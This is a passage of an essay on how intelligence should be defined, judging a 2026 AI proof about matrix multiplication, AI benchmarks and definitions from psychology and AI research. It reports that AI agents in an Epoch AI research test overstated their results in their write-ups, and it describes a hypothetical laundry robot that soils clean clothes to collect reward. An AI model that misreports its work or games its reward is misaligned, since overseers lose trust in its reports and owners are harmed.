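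The proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026) constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and the first step shows the sort of idea involved. Pass works with polynomials, but whole numbers can illustrate the step. Suppose we want 7 × 3, 7 × 4 and 7 × 5 but can multiply by 7 only twice. We multiply 7 by 3 − 400 and by 4 − 500, which gives −2,779 and −3,472. Adding a hundred times the second result to the first gives −349,979, which is 21 − 350,000. The middle terms cancel, and 21 and 35 are far enough apart to read off. The first result then gives us 28, because 21 + 2,779 = 2,800.

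This doesn't save any work yet, because the numbers we multiply are longer. But there is empty space between the 21 and the 35. Pass generalises a construction of OpenAI's, using this kind of space to get part of another product without making the numbers any longer. Combining many such steps brings the exponent as close to 9/4 as one likes.

On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof works by contradiction. If a method had a lower exponent, people could use it repeatedly to compress certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. The compression would eventually make these networks smaller than the minimum size set by a separate proof.

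The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions are used. For n = 1,024, that is about three million. Earlier results had shown only that it takes at least some fixed multiple of n², such as 2.5n², so the exponent could still have been 2, as many researchers expected. OpenAI expressed the result about the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

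### Who solved it, and how

Mathematicians had wanted to know the exponent for decades and had no ready way to find it, so they had a problem. It is less clear whether the model had one too, because OpenAI chose what it worked on. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But people also work on problems that others give them, and a fire officer still has a problem when someone else rings the alarm.

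The strict reading also requires the model to want the answer. Bennett's rule allows us to ascribe a want when it unites episodes that have nothing else in common. A system that works towards proofs in many different fields, by quite different steps, fits that rule much better than a slime mould's tubes do. Someone who thinks wanting requires more can say that the model served only other people's wants, and so solved their problem without having one of its own.

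It is also hard to say who or what applied the faculties. People trained the model, chose the problem and wrote the mathematics it drew on, so we could credit them together with the model, as Hutchins credited the navigation team. But mathematicians had known Strassen's theory for almost forty years without reaching 9/4, so the model seems to have supplied something they were missing. Most of the October results averaged about three hours of computing by OpenAI's measure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

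It did more than carry out a solution. The October proof improved on the best known value, and the November proof showed that nobody can lower it further, just as nobody can move three discs in fewer than seven moves. No programmer could have put either answer in a table. But 9/4 describes only how fast the work grows. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because the formula leaves out enormous constant factors, so there is still plenty of room for better methods for the matrices people actually use.

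Experts were astonished. Bill Gasarch wrote in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, said he had never expected proving an exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. Both were judging the result, while people who doubt that such systems are intelligent are usually more interested in how a system reached its result and whether it could do as well at something else.

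### Games, inventions and office work

How well AI systems do depends a great deal on the task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test of small, turn-based worlds without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the world behaves and plan a series of actions. The scoring compares the player's efficiency with people's. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every world and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

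AI systems have since become better at learning a game by playing it. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game, and that they improved almost as much as people did.

AI systems did much worse when they had to invent a new way of training AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. In the human method, which the agents had never seen, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In their write-ups,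 they overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew about the human method.

Having a precise test for a solution, as there is for a mathematical proof, does not fully explain when AI systems do well. The worlds in ARC-AGI-3 also had such a test when AI systems scored below 1% on them, and the training methods in Epoch's test had a clear measure of success. Epoch's task may have been harder because each idea needed a slow, expensive experiment. It also involved different models from the one that produced the October proofs, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even in mathematics, OpenAI published results in only 372 groups after trying about 4,000 problems.

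AI systems can find ordinary work difficult too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Such weaknesses may not last long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report rapid gains in abilities relevant to AI research and warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

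EVR's results were uneven too. He did well in the laboratory but badly at work. The causes may be quite different, but a single overall verdict would be as misleading for an AI system as for him.

### Faculties or only capabilities

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that impressive performance shows a capability, which isn't the same as intelligence. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it can't see an analogy between two of its methods or adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist who understands the inverse square law can do both. Doubling the distance between two planets cuts the gravitational pull between them to a quarter, and the same rule describes the force between electric charges and how sound spreads.

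In their view, intelligence means doing more with less. An intelligent person solves new problems quickly, with little energy and a small stock of ideas she can reuse. They think language models have so far done more with more, using enormous networks trained on enormous amounts of text. People can also change how they think within minutes of hearing an explanation, and according to the paper, nobody had yet shown the same in a language model.

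Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and his co-authors thought this finding was promising but inconclusive. Another study suggested that the representation was a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on the representation to predict legal moves. The difference matters for the proposed definition because a representation of the board could serve many ends and might support a faculty, while a separate rule for every situation would be closer to Block's table.

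One reply draws on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Krakauer and his co-authors themselves cite as evidence of how complicated these models are. When researchers at Anthropic asked one of the company's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity inside it that stood for Texas. When they replaced this with activity that stood for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". So the model used an intermediate step that also worked for other states, rather than only recalling a memorised answer to the question.

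The matrix proof is also hard to describe as a calculator's work, because the model used facts about polynomials to answer a question about matrices, and a calculator can't transfer a theory from one area to another. A short proof doesn't show that the process behind it was economical, as Krakauer and his co-authors could reply, but their demand for economy has the same weakness as Minsky's demand for speed. A mathematician who needed ten times as much food and sleep as her colleagues would be expensive to employ, but she wouldn't be less intelligent. Energy use seems to affect how efficient an intelligent system is, but not whether it is intelligent.

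Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, called AI a kind of "alien intelligence" in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She thinks that it works by non-human mechanisms and that researchers lack good ways to measure it. They could adapt methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain how they think either. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A psychologist discovered that Hans stopped tapping when he saw the questioner relax slightly. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

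That warning applies to many AI tests, because a system may be using a clue that the testers missed. Such a clue can't explain the result on the exponent of matrix multiplication, because no questioner knew the answer. An unfamiliar mechanism is no reason to deny that a system has faculties, just as it was no reason to deny them to Block's Martians. If a faculty is a power that can serve many ends and helps to discover or judge solutions, the October model very probably had a kind of memory and a kind of reasoning. There is much weaker evidence that AI systems judge well what is worth trying.

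### Intelligence without experience

None of this shows whether such a system experiences anything, because the proposed definition covers faculties, problems and solutions but not feelings. Block describes a creature that looks and acts like a person but has a network of tiny people in its head, who together reproduce the organisation of a human mind. On a functional definition, the creature is intelligent if its parts together perform the functions of memory and reasoning. That doesn't settle whether it has any experiences of its own, beyond those of the tiny people.

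The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Being You* (2021) that intelligence and consciousness can exist without each other. An animal doesn't need to be clever to feel pain, though we tend to link the two because we have both. Seth suspects that consciousness depends more on being alive and keeping a body going than on intelligence. If so, engineers could keep making machines more intelligent without ever making them conscious.

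Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain seem to show this separation on a small scale. They say they see nothing in part of their field of vision, but when persuaded to guess, they can often point to an object there. This condition, blindsight, shows that the brain can use some information without any reported experience of it. But the patients rarely use the information unless prompted, so experience may normally contribute something.

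The physicist Roger Penrose took the opposing view in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), arguing that intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires awareness, so an unaware machine could at most imitate intelligence. He thought the best evidence for this was mathematicians' insight, which he believed no computation could fully reproduce. The matrix result challenges that evidence. If the model needed understanding to find the proof, then by Penrose's reasoning it was aware, which few of his supporters would accept. If it didn't, then much of what people admire in mathematicians doesn't require understanding either.

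Another argument that intelligence needs a conscious subject starts from the word "problem". On the strict reading, there is a problem only if something wants the end state. Perhaps nothing can really want anything unless it could feel satisfied or frustrated. In that case only a conscious being could have a problem, and the definition would require consciousness without mentioning it. Avoiding this conclusion means reading "want" functionally too, as Bennett does. That seems reasonable, since people sometimes act for years on wants they aren't aware of, but the definition's wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

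The definition also doesn't settle how we should treat an intelligent system. A newborn baby can't solve the Tower of Hanoi, and nobody thinks this makes it acceptable to hurt her. If moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, a machine could solve every open problem in mathematics and still have none. Some philosophers think that having goals of one's own could be enough, even without feelings. On their view, we would need to know whether the model wanted to find the exponent, however well it did so.

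## How definitions from psychology and AI research judge the same cases

Two people can agree about everything OpenAI's model did in October 2026 and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they mean different things by the word. Experts also define it differently. Gignac and Szodorai note in *Defining intelligence* (2024) that when the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman surveyed two dozen experts, they received two dozen definitions. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Many of these mention problems or goals, as the proposed definition does, but some add conditions that affect whether colonies, experts and machines count as intelligent.

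### Capacity, degree and novelty

In 1994, 52 researchers signed a statement, still quoted by psychologists, that describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Solving problems is only one of the seven abilities. By this definition, the student who grasped a proof at a glance showed intelligence because she understood a complex idea, whether or not she had a problem to solve. But Gignac and Szodorai object that such definitions list examples of intelligence without giving the general concept behind them. The list doesn't help much with unfamiliar cases. A honeybee swarm solves a problem but presumably doesn't think abstractly, and the statement doesn't specify how many of the seven abilities are enough.

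Sternberg preferred to speak of "successful intelligence", the skill of achieving whatever you want in life, within your society and culture. In an interview that Legg and Hutter quote, his examples include getting good grades and becoming a good basketball player or actress. His definition lets people choose their own goals, but some people want less than others. Someone who only wants to watch television every evening will succeed completely, yet it would be odd to rank her above a scientist who achieves half of what she set out to do.

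Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive" processes. This resembles the proposed definition but replaces the problem with a goal and faculties with processes. The differences are mostly improvements. A capacity persists during sleep, so the sleeping mathematician remains intelligent. "Maximal" allows for degrees and refers to the best a person can do rather than what she usually does. The two can differ a good deal, since intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. "Perceptual-cognitive" excludes the strength of Chen's robot, and "novel" excludes typing a password.

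Novelty matters most to Gignac and Szodorai's argument because they use it to separate intelligence from expertise. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After about 250 hours of practice, two students could repeat 68 and 82 digits, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. But this kind of training is very specific. In another study, people who practised remembering digits didn't get better at remembering letters. Gignac and Szodorai conclude that such practice produces expertise, not intelligence. By their standard, the officer at the chemical plant mainly showed expertise, while the lieutenant who had to secure a woman on a road sign showed intelligence.

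The emphasis on novelty could exclude the planner who improved the bus timetable, because she may have been drawing up timetables for 20 years, which would make her goal a familiar one. The faster timetable could be called a new goal, but then typing a password slightly faster would be a new goal too. The words "or improve" in the proposed definition cover the planner without requiring her goal to be new.

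For AI, Gignac and Szodorai keep their definition but replace perceptual-cognitive processes with "computational algorithms", which covers almost everything a computer does. They concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence for intelligence was questionable. One of their main reasons was that developers often train systems on material that the tests contain. That reason doesn't apply to the exponent of matrix multiplication, so by their definition the system that found it achieved a novel goal.

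### What *g* is a fact about

Many psychologists prefer to start with measurements rather than a definition. From the correlations between scores on different mental tests, which average about 0.45 to 0.50, they infer a general factor called *g*. Omohundro (2011), in *What is intelligence?*, cites John Carroll's survey of studies of such tests, in which *g* accounted for 55% of the variation in scores. The survey also identified 69 narrower abilities.

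Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of *g*, thought it was a mistake to regard *g* as a psychological process. A psychologist can study how one person's memory works by testing that person alone, but can find *g* only by comparing people. If everyone in a town had the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no *g*, yet the townspeople could still solve problems. *g* describes how abilities vary together among people, so it doesn't compete with the proposed definition and can't be used to judge whether a particular ant colony is intelligent.

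Something within each person, such as how fast the brain processes information, may still help to produce *g*. In one study, 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions. Each person's scores on different abilities tended to rise and fall together, especially for two kinds of memory, though less strongly than scores vary together across people. This supports a shared cause, but it could partly reflect how tired people were on the day.

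In 2015, Stadler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between scores on intelligence tests and tests of complex problem solving, which also describes differences between people. Tests of complex problem solving often use a simulated world, such as a shop that a person has to run to reach a certain revenue. The correlation means that either score accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of people who are above average on one will be above average on the other, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

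The study compared two kinds of problem solving, since intelligence tests also consist of problems. The tests used short puzzles with one right answer, while the other tasks were long and each decision changed the situation. The weak correlation between them therefore doesn't show that intelligence is something other than problem solving. It is also only slightly below the average correlation between two mental tests, although a full intelligence test combines many abilities and would normally correlate more strongly than that with any one of them. Running a simulated shop seems to draw partly on abilities that the puzzles miss. EVR, who passed almost every test but couldn't manage an office, is an extreme example.

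### Goals, money and computing time

AI researchers tend to define intelligence in terms of goals. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, defined it in almost the same words in an interview with AIhub. He also borrowed Dennett's account of goals, so the dispute about thermostats applies to his definition too.

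The word "computational" in McCarthy's definition excludes money and muscle from intelligence. *playing taboo with intelligence* describes a hypothetical case in which Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars. She could then achieve many more goals, but she wouldn't be more intelligent. The proposed definition can also exclude money and muscle if it limits faculties to powers that help someone discover or judge a solution.

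McCarthy admitted that his definition was incomplete, because nobody could yet say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. He thought intelligence involves many mechanisms and a program could have some but not others, so he didn't expect a yes-or-no answer for every machine. He said chess programs played at grandmaster level by using large amounts of computation in place of understanding.

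Omohundro defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems using limited resources, since many tasks become easy with unlimited computation. For example, a program could list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each is a proof of a given theorem. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it, but nobody would credit it with mathematical insight. With 100 different symbols, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters, so any realistic limit on computation excludes the program. The same limit also excludes Block's lookup table.

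One way to apply such a limit is to divide what an agent achieves by the resources it uses, as *playing taboo with intelligence* does. If food counts as a resource, this would make the mathematician with the enormous appetite much less intelligent than her colleagues. The other way, which seems better, is to set a ceiling on resources that allows for her appetite but is far below what a blind search needs.

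### A score for every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned a goal-based definition into a formula. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change her guess. The same framework can describe chess, a maze or a laundry.

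The formula for an agent π is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and Legg and Hutter consider only environments where this total can't exceed 1. K is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

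Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter think that intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but it gives 58 for the fifth. An answer of 58 therefore fits the data too, but it would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

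Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist performs perfectly in the simplest and fails completely in the other two, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.5** | **0.525** |

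The generalist scores slightly higher than the specialist. If she scored 0.5 in every environment, her total would be 0.4375 and the specialist would beat her. A specialist who was perfect only in the most complex environment would get 0.125. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is a specialist of that kind. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

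Adding up performance across so many environments also reduces the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out 20 ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note if she says yes and loses it if she says no. A sensible player soon says yes every time. But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the 13th note, so a dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by saying no. The sensible player still made the more intelligent choice, and the same goes for the mathematician with the unproved conjecture.

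Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't also be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians can define precisely even though no set of tests can detect every hidden pattern. This is a good reply, but we still have only estimates for real cases.

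The weights are a more serious weakness, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a different language swapped the complexities of the first and third environments, the specialist's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, while the generalist's would stay at 0.525. Legg and Hutter note that changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages, but even ten bits change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

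The formula also doesn't depend on how an agent works. Legg and Hutter concede that a gigantic lookup table could score very high, but they don't mind, because they want machines that work well in many situations. Gignac and Szodorai object that the definition therefore doesn't distinguish computation from human thought, and that it doesn't require the goals to be new.

A robot can also be very good at getting rewards without doing what its owner wants. Chen imagines a laundry robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes and deliberately soils clean ones so that it can wash them again. That doesn't make it unintelligent. Under the proposed definition, it has cleverly solved its own problem of how to get rewards, even though it has made its owner's problem worse.

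### Learning and adapting

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like by giving it unlimited training data or building in knowledge beforehand. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to go beyond them.

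Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 2,000. On Chollet's definition the first seems more intelligent, though the comparison has to allow for any similar game she already played. A lookup table would rank lowest, since its programmers supplied all of its skill and it acquires none.

This is the best of these definitions for telling fast learners from well-prepared ones. It works less well for problems that someone solves only once. A skill is reliable performance at a kind of task, and a mathematician who has one brilliant idea for a proof may not have acquired a skill she can use again. Gignac and Szodorai similarly object that learning is only one of the many abilities that make up human intelligence.

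The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. His condition resembles the strict reading of "problem". A player who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi has all the knowledge she needs, so moving the discs requires no intelligence under either definition. According to Chen, Wang's definition was the most popular of nine in a survey of researchers and engineers, with 56% agreeing with it.

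Wang also gives more weight to the effort to adapt than to the outcome. This favours the unlucky mathematician, but it may also favour the crank, who also works with insufficient knowledge. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

Many things also adapt without much thought. Gignac and Szodorai mention skin that tans in the sun and birds that migrate partly by instinct. Wang can exclude the skin if it doesn't process information, but he can't exclude the birds on that ground, because they do. Natural selection is even harder for him to exclude. An evolving population adapts without any knowledge of what is coming, and Wang's wording doesn't require it to want anything, though the strict version of the proposed definition does.

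### Problem solving as one faculty of ten

The proposed definition treats problem solving as the whole of intelligence and faculties as the means, whereas Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list problem solving as one of ten faculties. Legg is one of those colleagues, but instead of his single formula, their paper recommends testing each faculty separately and reporting what proportion of a representative group of adults the system outperforms on each.

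Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had published a similar scheme a few months earlier in *A Definition of AGI*. They say that an AI system has general intelligence if it can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a leading psychological model of human cognition and group them under four headings (acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output), none of which is problem solving.

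Each of their ten abilities counts for 10% of the total score, so the total can hide a serious gap. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90%, although it would forget every customer it dealt with. The DeepMind profile would show the gap, but it doesn't produce a single number for comparing systems.

If these researchers are right that intelligence has ten parts, the proposed definition seems to get the relationship between faculties and problem solving backwards. It may also be circular. If problem solving is itself a faculty, then applying faculties to a problem can just mean applying problem solving to it, which explains nothing.

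But the conflict may be smaller than it looks. The DeepMind paper breaks problem solving down into representing the problem, retrieving relevant knowledge, dividing the task into smaller goals, planning actions and carrying out the plan. These steps draw on perception, memory, reasoning and other basic faculties. So Burnell and colleagues also think that people solve problems by applying faculties, and a defender of the definition can avoid circularity by counting only the eight basic ones as faculties.

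It is still disputed whether the other faculties count as intelligence in their own right or only because of what they help us do. A mathematician who lost her sight would score much lower on visual perception, but few people would say she had become less intelligent, provided she could still get the information she needed in other ways. According to the DeepMind paper, a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. This supports treating faculties as means to a solution, as the proposed definition does.

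Social cognition, the other composite faculty, is harder to treat as a means of solving problems. A man who sees at once that his friend is upset has understood something, though he may have had no problem in mind. Like the student who grasped the proof, he is a counterexample to the view that every use of intelligence solves a problem. His case fits the DeepMind list directly, since social cognition is on it.

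### Prediction in place of problems

Chen used Carnap's criteria to compare six kinds of definition, including intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems. He thinks "complex" is too vague and that this definition leaves the balance between breadth and depth unclear, such as whether someone who solves many problems fairly well is more intelligent than someone who solves a few perfectly. The proposed definition also leaves this unclear.

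Chen also worries about how well test results carry over to the world. He imagines a bank's AI system that judges loan applications very well when the applicants are Japanese men between 25 and 40 but does little better than guessing when a 50-year-old American applies, so its apparent intelligence would depend on which applicants were in the test.

His third worry is that problem solving will become useless as a measure when AI systems can solve every problem people set. We would then need harder problems, and we wouldn't know the answers. Judging answers would be easier in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that no person could have found, than in tasks like choosing a research project, where it may take years to find out whether an answer was good.

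Chen prefers to define intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He adds the second half because a definition based on prediction alone would count a weather forecasting system as intelligent. It also wouldn't distinguish between two people who both expect rain when only one takes an umbrella.

Chen separates predictions that an agent makes on its own initiative, such as when planning a trip, from those that are immediate reactions, such as seeing that a car is about to hit you. The first kind requires knowledge of the world, reasoning about what would happen, and a willingness to revise the prediction given new information. He thinks AI systems mainly make the second kind.

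Chen's definition fits some cases very well. The lieutenant on the overpass correctly predicted that the harness would be dangerous but wrongly predicted that the ladder belt would hold. Chen's definition explains what went wrong in the lieutenant's thinking, which the proposed definition doesn't.

But a proof that no method of matrix multiplication has an exponent below 9/4 isn't a prediction about the future. Saying that the model predicted which steps would work stretches "predict", just as others stretch "problem" to cover getting a joke. "Benefit" is no easier to apply. A bee swarm benefits from a good home, but it isn't clear that a model benefits from a proof, so we have to decide who benefits, just as we had to decide whose problem it was.

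### Whether there is one scale

The philosopher Tim Crane doubts that any of these definitions could describe a hidden nature of intelligence, because he thinks there isn't one. He told Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. People who think unintelligently are still thinking. When we call someone's thinking intelligent, we are judging how well she thinks in a particular context.

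Some people reason poorly about mathematics but have sharp insight into other people, and we call that insight intelligence too. Crane considers it a narrow stipulation to reserve the word for what IQ tests measure. He concludes that people, animals and machines could not be ranked on a single scale from a bacterium at the bottom to a famous philosopher at the top, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

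His first point explains why the proposed definition couldn't separate the mathematician from the crank, since the definition describes what they do without evaluating it. But evaluative judgements can be precise once people agree on a standard. "Good at chess" is evaluative, yet chess players have used numerical ratings for decades.

Crane is more convincing about the single scale. Suppose one AI system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in social understanding, while another scores 60 in both. If the two abilities count equally, the first system has the higher average, 65 to 60. If social understanding counts double, the first system's average falls to about 57 and the second ranks higher. The ranking depends on weights that someone has to choose, as Legg and Hutter did when they gave simpler environments more weight.

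The choice of weights matters less for people than for machines, because the correlations behind *g* mean that different reasonable weights usually rank people similarly. We can't assume the same when comparing a person, a bee swarm and an AI system.

We can still compare some systems without a single scale. If one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at one or more, it ranks higher whatever positive weights we give the tasks. A machine that beat the best people at every intellectual task would rank above them in this sense, so we can define superintelligence without the scale that Crane rejects.

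### Nine cases under five definitions

The table gives the verdict each definition seems to support. The first column uses a strict reading of the proposed definition, except that a new answer reached by an inherited method counts as finding a solution. The other columns use the definitions of Gignac and Szodorai (novel goals), Legg and Hutter (many environments), Chollet (efficient learning) and Chen (prediction and benefit). The Legg and Hutter column gives rough levels because their formula produces a score.

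| Case | Solving problems | Novel goals | Many environments | Efficient learning | Prediction and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap film | No | No | Almost none | No | No |
| Slime mould in a maze | No, or barely | No | Very low | Little sign of it | No |
| Honeybee swarm choosing a home | Yes | Not covered | Low | Little | Doubtful |
| Navigation team without its compass | Yes | Members only | High | Yes | Members only |
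| Fire officer at the chemical plant | Yes | Mostly expertise | High | Mostly in his training | Yes |
| Mathematician asleep | No | Yes | High | Yes | Yes |
| EVR at work | Less than before | Yes | Lower than before | Yes | Predicts well, benefits little |
| Lookup table | No | No | High, if it covers enough | No | No |
| OpenAI's October model | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |

The sleeping mathematician is the easiest disagreement to explain. The other four definitions describe an ability, and only the proposed one describes an activity.

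None of the five definitions counts the soap film as intelligent to any real extent. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, treats intelligence as a property of all systems, including physical ones, but he adds that natural physical systems don't make goals, choose between paths or correct their errors. The other definitions exclude the film for these same reasons.

Whether the swarm and the navigation team count as intelligent depends partly on what kinds of things can have intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence only for humans and artificial systems, so their definition doesn't apply to a swarm, and a team's intelligence has to belong to its members. Legg and Hutter accept anything that acts. The AI textbook page *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (artint.info) similarly counts companies and countries as agents and judges them solely by how they act. The swarm still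 scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can do so few things. It also scores low on Chollet's definition because it inherits most of its method, while the sailors developed a better way of adding up bearings within a few dozen attempts. Chen's definition fits the individual sailors, since each could foresee the result of an addition, but nobody on the team predicted the arrangement that emerged.

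How intelligent the fire officer's success was depends on how a definition treats experience. Under Chollet's definition, and Gignac and Szodorai's, he gets less credit for intelligence that day because his long practice explains much of his success. Under Chen's, his experience doesn't count against him, because it allowed him to predict how water would affect the foam.

EVR does well on Gignac and Szodorai's definition because they ask what a person can do at best, and he still scored in the superior range. Chollet's definition gives a similar result because EVR learned quickly in the laboratory, keeping up with changing rules for sorting cards. Legg and Hutter would rate him lower because there were many goals he could no longer achieve. Chen's definition describes him most exactly, because he could predict as well as anyone how a situation would develop but failed to use the prediction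 to his own advantage.

The lookup table scores high only under Legg and Hutter's definition, and only if its entries cover many environments, not just conversation. The other definitions all require a process between the question and the answer, such as search, learning or prediction.

The October model is the most uncertain case. Nobody has tested it across anything like Legg and Hutter's range of environments. For Chollet, its enormous training counts against it and how much the result it proved differed from the mathematics it had learned counts in its favour, but there is no agreed way to weigh the two. Under the proposed definition, the amount of training doesn't matter. The model counts as intelligent if wanting can be a matter of how a system behaves, but someone who thinks that wanting requires feeling would change that entry to no.
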